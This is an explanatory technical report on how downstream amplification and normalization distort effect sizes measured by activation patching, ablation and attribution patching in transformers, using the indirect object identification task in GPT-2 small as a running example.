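# How downstream amplification distorts the measured size of causal interventions in transformers

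## What patching and ablation measure

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these networks through their internal parts, and their main experimental method is the causal intervention. They change the activation of one part (the numbers it outputs on a given text), run the rest of the network, and measure how much the final output changes. The size of that output change, called the effect size, usually serves as the measure of how much the part matters. However, each layer between the part and the output can enlarge or shrink the original change as it passes through, which is called downstream amplification. The effect size therefore depends on both the part under study and everything that comes after it.

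### The model and the task

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical encoding of the token. Every later part of the model adds its own vector to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original encoding and all the vectors added so far.

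Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which run in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). A head moves information along the text by taking it from the stream at some token positions and adding it to the stream at another. The MLP works on each position separately, passing the vector there through a bank of neurons and adding the result back to the stream. A component is any part on which a researcher can intervene, whether a head, an MLP, a single neuron or a learned feature, which is a direction in the activations that a separately trained network has identified.

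After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit, and tokens with higher logits have higher probabilities.

Much of the research on interventions uses one small task, indirect object identification. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes such sentences. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was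 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means that the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. A component that makes names in general more likely raises both logits, so its effect cancels out in the difference. Unlike a probability, the logit difference is also nearly linear in the final residual stream. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the corresponding probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference also rises when the wrong name's logit falls, so an intervention that merely damages a model confident in "John" looks like progress towards "Mary".

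### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a component's activation with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the component's activation on a different prompt.

The choice of replacement value affects the results of an ablation. Wang and colleagues first replaced activations with zeros and got noisy results. They argued that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on the average activation as a kind of constant offset. They switched to average activations over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as one in which John and Mary go to the shop and Alice hands over the drink. This average keeps what the sentences share, including their structure and where names belong, but removes the information about which name appeared twice.

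Activation patching is more targeted. It needs a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. Let the clean prompt be the one above, and let the corrupted prompt be "John and Mary went to the shop; Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations. There are then two ways to proceed:

- *Corrupted into clean*, or noising: run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls, the model needed that component's clean activation. This is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt.
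- *Clean into corrupted*, or denoising: run the corrupted prompt and insert the clean activation. If the model now leans towards "Mary", that one activation was enough to bring the behaviour back.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) follows the usual description, in which noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two earlier ones, A and B. If C needs both, denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, since B is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either restores the behaviour, while noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) describes noising as the current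 default for judging the importance of components.

Patching also detects only the effects of activations that differ between the two prompts. Both sentences in the pair above repeat a name, so a head that signals that some name occurred twice, but not which one, has the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. If Alice gives the drink in the corrupted prompt, no name repeats there, and patching the same head can have an effect. An effect size therefore depends on the pair of prompts and the output measure as well as the component.

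### Total, direct and indirect effects

When a researcher patches a head in layer 3, every component after it recomputes its output from a changed residual stream, and the measured effect includes all of those changes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses definitions from causal inference to separate a component's direct effect from its effect through later components. The definitions apply to an intervention that changes the component's activation from *a* to *a′* while the prompt stays the same.

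The **total effect** is the change in the output measure when everything downstream responds freely. Ablation and patching measure this.

The **direct effect** is the change in the output when the experimenter holds every other component at its original activation, so that the intervention affects the output only through the residual stream.

The **indirect effect** is the change when the component keeps its original activation *a*, while later components take the values they would have had if the activation were *a′*.

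In a purely linear network the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total. In a transformer they need not.

In the example prompt, a head that adds "Mary" to the stream at the last position can have a large direct effect. A head that marks the second "John" as a repetition has no direct effect, because it writes at the position of that "John", and its output can't affect the final prediction unless a later head moves it to the last position.

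Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct effect from a single unmodified run. It projects the component's output onto the unembedding direction for the right token (or for "Mary" minus "John"), keeping the final rescaling at its value from that run. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) contrasts this with ablation, which also captures the component's effects through later components. In a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures of importance correlated poorly in all but the late layers.

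The literature uses "indirect effect" in two senses. McGrath and colleagues change a component and use the term for the effect that runs through whatever comes after it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues change the prompt and use the term for the share of that change that runs through the patched component, so an ordinary patching result is itself an indirect effect in their sense. This report uses the first sense.

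### Attribution patching

Exact patching is expensive, since every component at every position needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives it for the clean-into-corrupted direction. With *m* for the output measure and *a* for the activation,

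$$\Delta m \;\approx\; (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted run}}$$

The gradient on the right gives, for each coordinate of the activation, the rate at which the output measure changes as that coordinate changes slightly, including effects through all later layers. The formula multiplies each coordinate's change by its rate and sums the results. Two forward passes provide the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component. Nanda estimated that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 when patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Kramár and colleagues use the noising version, which takes the gradient on the clean run and reverses the sign of the difference.

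The estimate is fairly accurate for small changes, such as the output of one head, but poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at some layer. It also fails where the response is flat at the starting point and steep further along. Kramár and colleagues found this in attention heads that already place nearly all their weight on one token. The gradient there is close to zero, even though a full patch may shift the head's attention elsewhere.

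The formula is useful for studying amplification because it separates two factors. When *a* is the vector that a component adds to the residual stream, the first factor is the written change, which is the difference the intervention makes to that vector. The second factor describes how the rest of the model responds. An exact patching experiment returns a single number that combines both.

### Normalization

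That remainder includes normalization, an easily overlooked step that transformers repeatedly use to rescale their vectors and keep them in a workable range. LayerNorm takes the vector at one token position, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which is proportional to the vector's length. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. The divisor is the normalization scale, and the model recomputes it for each token every time it normalizes. An intervention that changes the stream can therefore change the scale, which changes the size of everything else in the stream as later components receive it.

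GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. Most open models released after 2023, including the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use RMSNorm (*Bug or Feature²*, 2026). The original 2017 transformer normalized the stream after every addition. The standard layout today is pre-norm, in which the model normalizes a copy of the stream before each attention or MLP layer, leaves the stream itself unnormalized, and normalizes once more before the unembedding (Ren, Wang and colleagues, *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, 2026).

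Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 open models, and all but four were pre-norm. Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of each block, while the two OLMo 2 models normalize only the output. Gemma 3 also normalizes both (Raschka, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*), and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this layout in a more recent model. In these designs, normalization can change the size of a block's output before it enters the stream, so the written change has to be measured after the output normalization.

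### Effect sizes as rankings

Researchers usually use effect sizes to rank components and decide which ones to study. The usual goal is to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components that together account for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the name task that contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

Researchers still commonly rank heads by the effect of patching them. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a typical example, studies how cues in a prompt sway a model's choice of answer. It patches every head in a band of middle layers one at a time, ranks the heads by how much of the original behaviour each patch recovers, and for most models then patches the top 8 or 16 together. Researchers also judge new methods by how well they rank heads. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares a circuit-finding method with six others by having each rank GPT-2 small's heads and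 then corrupting the top few. The best ranking is the one whose first heads do the most damage when corrupted.

When a circuit includes only the top-ranked heads, an error in a head's estimated effect can change whether that head is included. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives an example from the name task. One head in layer 4 ranks 7th by exact patching, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, which leaves it out of a circuit of 20 heads. The error comes from the linear estimate, so exact patching avoids it.

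Downstream amplification is a different problem because it also affects exact patching. For example, two heads, A and B, might write vectors of the same length at the last position of the example prompt, each adding 1 unit of logit difference in favour of "Mary" on its own. The vectors point in slightly different directions, and a later MLP layer responds to A's direction by adding another 1.5 units for "Mary". Ablating B lowers the logit difference by 1 unit, while ablating A lowers it by 2.5. Ablation would therefore rank A above B, and level with a third head that wrote two and a half times as strongly but had no downstream amplification.

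Heimersheim and Nanda also note that ordinary component patching can't distinguish between a component A that affects the output only through a later component B and one that affects the output directly while B reads its signal and boosts it. Distinguishing these cases requires path patching, which sends the altered activation to one chosen target and the original activation to everything else.

The figure of 2.5 correctly measures how much the model's answer depends on head A, but it overstates by a factor of two and a half how strongly the head itself promotes "Mary". A researcher cannot detect this discrepancy from the figure alone.

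## How later layers multiply an intervention's effect

### Size, gain and direction

For a small intervention, the attribution patching formula splits an effect into three factors. Let δ be the written change, and let *g* be the gradient of the output measure *m* at the point where the component adds to the residual stream. Then

$$\Delta m \;\approx\; g\cdot\delta \;=\; \|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

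where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The length of δ is the size of the written change. The length of *g* is the downstream gain, which is the most that one unit of written change can move the output measure. The cosine is the fraction of that maximum that this particular change achieves. It is 1 when the change points along the gradient, 0 when the two are perpendicular, and negative when the change lowers the output measure.

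A toy example shows how gain can reverse a ranking. Component A, in an early layer, writes 1 unit, and the later layers have a gain of 5. Component B, in a late layer, writes 4 units with a gain of 1. Both changes point along their gradients.

| Component | Size of written change | Downstream gain | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A ranks first by effect size, although B wrote four times as much. Attribution patching gives the same order because its gradient contains the same gain. Both methods reverse the ranking by amount written whenever A's advantage in gain (here a factor of 5) exceeds B's advantage in size (here a factor of 4).

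### Gain as a product of layers

Each later layer takes in the stream and adds something to it, so $x_{k+1} = x_k + f_k(x_k)$. Here $x_k$ stands for the vectors at all token positions together, since attention moves information between them. A small change δ in $x_k$ becomes $J_k\delta$ in $x_{k+1}$, where $J_k = I + \partial f_k/\partial x_k$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of all its partial derivatives. Applying this layer after layer, from the stream just after the component to the final stream $x_L$, gives the gradient:

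$$g^\top \;=\; \nabla m(x_L)^\top\, J_{L-1}\cdots J_{l+1}\,J_l$$

The identity matrix *I* in each factor comes from the residual connection, which passes the stream on unchanged. With two later layers whose own derivatives are *P* and *Q*, the product is (I + Q)(I + P) = I + P + Q + QP. The first term is the direct effect, and the other three are the effects through the first layer, the second, or both. With ten later layers there are 1,024 such terms, which can reinforce or cancel one another.

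An early component has more layers after it, but not necessarily a higher gain. *AG-REPA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derived the same product for an audio-generating transformer and noted that it may amplify, preserve or attenuate a change. When layers were removed one at a time, the first three had consistently large effects on the output, while layers 16 to 24 had small ones, even though the deepest layers held the most information about the meaning of the speech. High gain in the early layers or large outputs from them would each produce this pattern, and removing a layer does not distinguish between the two.

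Gain also varies with the prompt. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, worked out how the output *a* of one attention head responds to a small change in its input $u_j$ at an earlier token *j*:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u_j} \;=\; p_j W_V \;+\; p_j\,(v_j - a)\,\frac{(W_K^\top q)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The first term is the change that the head copies through its value matrix $W_V$. The second arises because the change also alters how much attention token *j* receives. It depends on the head's query *q*, key matrix $W_K$, dimension $d_h$, and the difference between the token's value vector $v_j$ and the head's current output. Both terms are proportional to $p_j$, the head's current attention weight on the token. If that weight is near zero, a change written at the token has almost no effect through that head. On another prompt, where the head attends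 to the token, the same change can have a large effect.

Researchers also can't calculate a useful gain from the weights alone. Khemais derived two upper limits from the formula and compared them with measurements at 12 sites in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The limit that used the actual activations was 12 to 111 times too high. The limit that used only the weights was another four to six orders of magnitude higher for a single head. Multiplying such limits over many layers would give a number too large to be useful, so researchers have to compute gain with a backward pass on the prompt in question.

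### An average measure of gain between layers

Research on how to initialize neural networks offers a summary of the gain between any two layers. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, introduced the averaged partial Jacobian norm, and Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, extended its analysis to transformers. For *n* token positions and a stream of width *d*, the norm from layer *l* to a later layer *l′* is

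$$\mathcal{J}^{\,l',l} \;=\; \frac{1}{nd}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\sum_{s,t,i,j}\left(\frac{\partial h^{l'}_{s,i}}{\partial h^{l}_{t,j}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $h^l_{t,j}$ is coordinate *j* of the stream at position *t*, and the expectation runs over random initial weights. The square root of this number is the typical factor by which a small change in a random direction grows between the two layers. A norm of 4 means that such a change doubles in length.

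Doshi and colleagues showed that in very wide networks without attention, the norm is a product of one factor per layer, so factors even slightly above 1 compound. A factor of 1.1 per layer gives a norm of almost 10 after 24 layers. Because the norm measures squared length, a random change roughly triples in length.

Growth is much slower in the pre-norm layout that most current models use. For a network of *B* blocks (one attention layer and one MLP each), Alekseev derived a norm from block *b* to the end that grows like $(B/b)^\zeta$, where the exponent ζ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the scale of the initial weights. With the default initialization of Alekseev's vision transformer, ζ is about 0.66. At that value, the length of a random change would grow by a factor of about 1.6 from block 32 to the end of a 128-block model. The growth is slow because the residual stream vector gets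 longer with depth and normalization divides by its length, so each further block responds less to a change of fixed size.

These results describe untrained networks, and trained networks behave differently. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed full layer Jacobians for three trained language models. The early layers mostly rotated changes, while the late layers mostly stretched or shrank them along fixed directions. Together the layers concentrated changes in a small fraction of the stream's dimensions. In such a model, a change along a favoured direction can persist to the output while an equally large change along another direction dies out, so an average over random directions doesn't describe either one.

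The averaged norm also counts movement in the stream or the logits that has no effect on the prediction. For example, *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper therefore measures amplification only in directions that alter the prediction, and treats this as the only meaningful way to measure it in language models, which have some 50,000 possible outputs. The gradient *g* is more specific still, since it follows one chosen output measure on one prompt.

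### When gain cancels

Attention heads in the same layer add their outputs to the stream at the same point. At a given position on a given prompt they therefore share the same gradient, and the ratio of their effects is

$$\frac{\Delta m_A}{\Delta m_B} \;\approx\; \frac{\|\delta_A\|\cos\theta_A}{\|\delta_B\|\cos\theta_B}$$

The gain cancels, so its size can't change how these heads rank against each other, but the direction each head writes in still can. If two heads write equally long vectors, one with a cosine of 0.25 and the other with a cosine of 0.10, their effects differ by a factor of 2.5, even though the corresponding angles are about 76 and 84 degrees.

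Heads in the same layer share a gradient, but few of the comparisons that researchers make are between such heads. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and only 792 of them, about 8%, share a layer. A head and the MLP in its layer don't share a gradient in GPT-2 either, because the MLP comes after the head and responds to its output.

Even within a layer, the gains don't cancel when an experiment combines several positions. Researchers often patch a head at every position at once. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) does this for the name task. The measured effect is then a sum over positions, each with its own gain, so a head scores higher if it writes at a high-gain position.

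Averaging over prompts has the same consequence. Suppose the gain is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. Head A writes 3 units in the direction of the gradient on the first prompt and 1 on the second, while head B writes 1 on the first and 3 on the second. Both heads write 2 units on average, but A's average effect is 3 and B's is 5.

### The output measure as the last stage of gain

The gradient starts from the output measure, so the last factor in the product depends on which measure is used. Probability rescales the logits, whereas the logit difference does not and would be exactly linear in the final residual stream if the normalization scale stayed fixed. If the model's only candidates are "Mary" and "John", and *p* is the probability of "Mary", the slopes with respect to the logit difference are as follows.

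| Output measure | Slope | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log probability of "Mary" | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "Mary" | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

The same small change in the logits moves the probability about 25 times less when the model is 99% sure than when it is undecided. On a single prompt with only two candidates, this scaling factor is the same for every component, so it doesn't change their ranking. When effects are combined across prompts, it gives more weight to prompts where the model is unsure.

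Larger changes also distort the relative sizes of components' effects when they are measured in probability. From a starting probability of 0.03, a component that adds 1 to the logit difference raises the probability by about 0.05, while one that adds 2 raises it by about 0.16. The second component's effect is twice as large in logits but more than three times as large in probability.

Zhang and Nanda compared probability and logit difference as measures of patching effects in GPT-2 XL. They patched MLP outputs, five layers at a time, in prompts to be completed with a fact about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping in a different subject, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large by probability but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. When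 they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

Measuring effects in probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the right name in the name task. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold. When they used a stronger corruption, with three unrelated names, the probability was 0.0005 and neither head could be detected this way. Both were still visible in the logit difference.

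The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run, so it registers changes to any token, including many unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a good choice for comparing the full output. But gain affects it differently from the other measures. A noising experiment starts from the clean run, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its slope is also zero. The leading term of the effect is therefore quadratic, and for two candidates it is ½ p(1 − p) times the square of the change in logit difference. If two components have small effects on the logit difference in the ratio 5 to 4, their effects on KL divergence are in the ratio 25 to 16.

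KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the output, so small effects get very small scores. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) scored the connections between components by the divergence that ablating each one causes. In GPT-2 medium, the median score was 3 × 10⁻⁸, and rounding errors affected scores below about 10⁻⁶. These errors changed which weak connections passed a threshold but had little effect on the ranking of the strongest. Rounding a token's probability down to zero can also make the divergence infinite, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports for the small model Pythia-160M.

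### Dividing by the gap between clean and corrupted runs

Researchers often report an effect as a share of the total difference between the two prompts. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda use

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *LD* is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result in full. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a related score, the fractional decrease in the logit difference.

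Dividing an effect by the gap removes any scaling that the whole experiment shares. If one model's logits are all twice as large as another's, its effects and its gap are also twice as large, so the two models get the same scores. This makes results easier to compare between models and tasks.

Dividing each effect by the prompt's gap doesn't remove differences in gain between components, because all components on a prompt share the same divisor. If the gap in the toy example is 10, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4, in the same order as before. Over many prompts, the division changes how much each prompt counts, and a prompt with a very small gap can dominate the average. To remove the difference between A and B, each component would need its own divisor, such as its gain.

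### Patching and ablation make different written changes

Two interventions on the same component can have different effects even when the gain is identical. Khemais (2026) proved this for a simplified model in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. In the model, component *i* adds a fixed direction $v_i$ to the stream, multiplied by an amount $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the prompt *x*. A linear function of the stream gives a score *s*, and the sign of *s* is the model's decision. The read-out weight $\beta_i$ is the change in *s* per unit of $v_i$. Components don't respond to one another, so $\beta_i$ represents the combined effect of gain and direction.

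Take two prompts, A and B, with a positive score on A and a negative one on B. Inserting the component's activation from A into the run on B changes the score by

$$\beta_i\,\bigl(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\bigr)$$

while ablating the component on B changes it by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on how much it contributes on one of them, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. For example, a component that contributes 3 units on both prompts has a patching effect of zero and an ablation effect of three times its read-out weight.

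Khemais also constructed the opposite case. Two components each have a read-out weight of 1 and contribute 1 on prompt A and −½ on prompt B. Nothing else affects the score, so it is 2 on A and −1 on B. Patching either component's value from A into B adds 1.5, which brings the score to 0.5 and flips the decision. Ablating either one on B adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the answer when patched, but ablation shows that neither is necessary to keep it. Neither component reacts to the loss of the other, so this redundancy does not come from self-repair, as redundancy usually suggests.

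Khemais found the same disagreement in a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task. Patching one MLP output recovered a median of 104% of the difference between the prompts and flipped the answer 85% of the time. Removing the corresponding directions from that MLP's weights still left 57% of answers correct. In the companion study of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Khemais compared patching a set of six components with setting the same six to zero, for each of five pairs of prompts from the name task. The two effects differed by 0.22 to 0.85 on the recovery scale. The theorem doesn't give a value for this gap, and real components do respond to one another, so the experiment confirms that the two methods disagree but doesn't establish why.

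The theorem may also help explain a result from *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers. In one comparison, the last of 32 MLPs made the largest direct contribution to the score, 5.60 units, yet had almost no patching effect. The first MLP had a patching effect of 30.31. The library's documentation attributes the weak effect of late MLPs to parallel paths that compensate. This explanation is hard to apply to the last MLP, because only the final normalization comes after it. The last MLP would also have a small patching effect if its output were large but nearly the same in both runs.

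### Where the first-order account stops holding

The gradient describes the response to a very small change. For a change of any size, the exact effect replaces *g* with its average along the straight path from the original activation to the new one:

$$\Delta m \;=\; \delta\cdot\int_0^1 g(x + t\,\delta)\,dt$$

The effect can still be split into gain, size and direction, but the gain now depends on the written change. Two heads in the same layer start from the same gradient but then follow different paths, so they may no longer have the same gain.

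How large a change can be before this matters depends on the model and the intervention. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed small finite changes around a single token through the layers of a language model. The changes grew in the middle layers and shrank in the late ones, but their size at each layer stayed almost exactly proportional to their initial size (the fitted exponent was 0.993, where 1 is strict proportionality). Patches between prompts are often much larger than these deliberately small changes, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* traces most of the resulting error to the response of the later network. Estimates based on curvature at the component differed from that response by factors of 2 to 66 and barely correlated with it.

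Attribution patching can get the sign of an effect wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with exact patching in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one model, π0.5, its estimates were fairly close to the exact effects in early layers for most kinds of altered instruction, but were increasingly too small in later layers. For instructions with a changed direction, it predicted its largest positive effect, but the exact effect was negative.

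Near-cancellation between direct and indirect effects causes errors at much smaller sizes. If a component's direct effect is 5 and its indirect effect is −4.9, the total is 0.1, and a 2% error in the indirect effect can reduce the estimate to almost zero. Kramár and colleagues found such components among the worst misses of attribution patching, including two whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times their total effects.

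A component's gain can also depend on whether the intervention starts from the clean or the corrupted run, because the gradient can differ between the two prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the resulting interaction effect is negligible when the model is nearly affine (linear apart from a constant) between the clean and patched activations.

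## How normalization changes the size of an effect

Normalization is one reason why a transformer isn't affine, because an intervention can change the scale by which the model divides the stream.

### The formulas and their derivative

Let *x* be the stream at one token position, with *d* coordinates. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, write the two standard normalizations in essentially this form:

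$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2+\varepsilon}$$

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x}{s}, \qquad s=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\|x\|^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here μ is the mean of the coordinates, γ and β are learned weights and biases, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The divisors σ and *s* are the normalization scales. Apart from ε, *s* is the length of *x* divided by √*d*, so RMSNorm moves every vector onto a sphere of radius √*d* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025, *Angular Steering*). The learned weights then scale each coordinate by a fixed amount. The output therefore depends on the direction of *x* but not on its length.

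The Jacobian shows what this does to a small change. Khemais derives it for RMSNorm:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{RMSNorm}}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{s}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\left(I-\frac{x\,x^\top}{d\,s^2}\right)$$

The matrix in brackets removes nearly all of a change's component along *x*. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and *s* = 4, less than a millionth of that component survives. Normalization scales a change perpendicular to *x* by 1/*s*, before the learned weights are applied. A change at 30 degrees to *x* loses half its length before the division by *s*.

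LayerNorm does the same to the stream after subtracting its mean. It also erases any change that adds the same amount to every coordinate.

### Removing a component from the final stream

Most ablations are too large for a derivative to give their exact effect, but that effect is easy to work out at the last step of the model. Let *r* be the final stream at the last position, *c* the vector one component added to it, and *s* the final scale. Let *u* be the unembedding row for "Mary" minus the row for "John", with the learned weights γ multiplied in. With RMSNorm, the logit difference is *u·r/s*. With LayerNorm, *r* and *c* stand for the vectors after mean subtraction, and β adds a constant that the ablation doesn't change.

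Now remove *c* and hold every other component at its original output. The stream becomes *r − c*, for which the model computes a new scale *s′*. The logit difference falls by

$$\frac{u\cdot r}{s}-\frac{u\cdot(r-c)}{s'} \;=\; \frac{u\cdot c}{s'} \;+\; u\cdot r\left(\frac1s-\frac1{s'}\right)$$

This is the true direct effect. The first term is the component's own contribution at the new scale, and the second comes from rescaling the whole stream. Direct logit attribution keeps the old scale and gives *u·c/s*, so it misses the second term. It also divides the first term by *s* instead of *s′*. The true effect exceeds this estimate by

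$$u\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac1s-\frac1{s'}\right)$$

The error is therefore the change in what all the *other* components contribute.

Suppose that the unnormalized logit difference *u·r* is 12 and the scale is 4, which gives a logit difference of 3.0. The component supplies 4 of the 12, so direct logit attribution gives it 4/4 = 1.0. The true effect depends on what its removal does to the scale:

| New scale | Own contribution | Rescaling of the stream | Drop in logit difference |
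|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |

If the scale falls to 3, the remaining 8 units give a logit difference of 2.67, and the measured drop is only a third of the frozen-scale figure. If the scale rises to 5, they give 1.6, and the drop is 40% larger than the frozen-scale figure. At a scale of 2.67 there would be no drop, and at any smaller scale removing a component that favours "Mary" would raise the logit difference. Removing a component that writes nothing in the direction *u* can also change the logit difference. If the removal lowers the scale from 4 to 3, the logit difference rises from 3 to 4, although direct logit attribution assigns that component an effect of zero.

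Whether the scale rises or falls depends on how *c* lies relative to everything else in the stream. With *q = r − c* for the rest,

$$s^2-s'^2=\frac{\|c\|^2+2\,c\cdot q}{d}$$

Removing a component perpendicular to the rest of the stream always lowers the scale. The scale rises only if the component points far enough against the rest that 2*c·q* is below −‖*c*‖². When the rest of the stream favours the right answer, a fall in the scale makes the ablation look partly repaired even though no later component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda measured how much this change in scale contributes to self-repair.

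The scale changes in the table are large. If *c* is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, it must be about two-thirds as long as the whole stream for its removal to lower the scale from 4 to 3. Removing a perpendicular component a tenth as long as the stream lowers the scale by only 0.5%, which would add about 0.015 to a remaining logit difference of 3. Removing a component of the same length that points in exactly the same direction as the stream lowers the scale by 10% but does not change the output. Direct logit attribution would still assign that component a tenth of the logit difference.

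For a small component, the two influences combine into a simple rule:

$$\text{drop}\;\approx\;\frac{u\cdot r}{s}\left(\frac{u\cdot c}{u\cdot r}-\frac{r\cdot c}{\|r\|^2}\right)$$

The first fraction is the component's share of the unnormalized logit difference, and the second is its share of the stream's length, measured along the stream's direction. When the logit difference is positive, removing the component lowers it only if the first fraction is larger than the second.

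Both sets of shares add up to 1 over all the vectors in the stream, so these first-order effects add up to zero. This agrees with Kanavalau and colleagues' proof that, after normalization, the gradient of any differentiable loss has no component along the final stream. The frozen-scale figures instead add up to the full logit difference. They are useful for dividing the model's output among its components, but they don't predict what removing each component would do.

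Unless the researcher freezes the normalization scale during the backward pass, attribution patching includes the scale's first-order response, because the gradient passes through the normalization.

### Normalization before later components

In the standard pre-norm layout, the same rescaling happens at the ablated token before every later attention and MLP layer. Other tokens keep their scales until attention carries some of the change to them.

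Khemais worked out the nearest case, in which a head's output passes through a normalization on its way to the MLP in the same layer. Let $r_1$ be the stream after attention, η the vector that the ablation removes from it, and *G* the normalization and MLP taken together. The MLP's output then changes by

$$G(r_1-\eta)-G(r_1)\;\approx\;-\,DG(r_1)\,\eta$$

where *DG* is the derivative of the MLP multiplied by the normalization Jacobian above. The error of the approximation shrinks with the square of η. Ablating a head therefore generally changes its own layer's MLP output even if the experimenter leaves the MLP alone. Ablating only the MLP doesn't change the head, which has already run.

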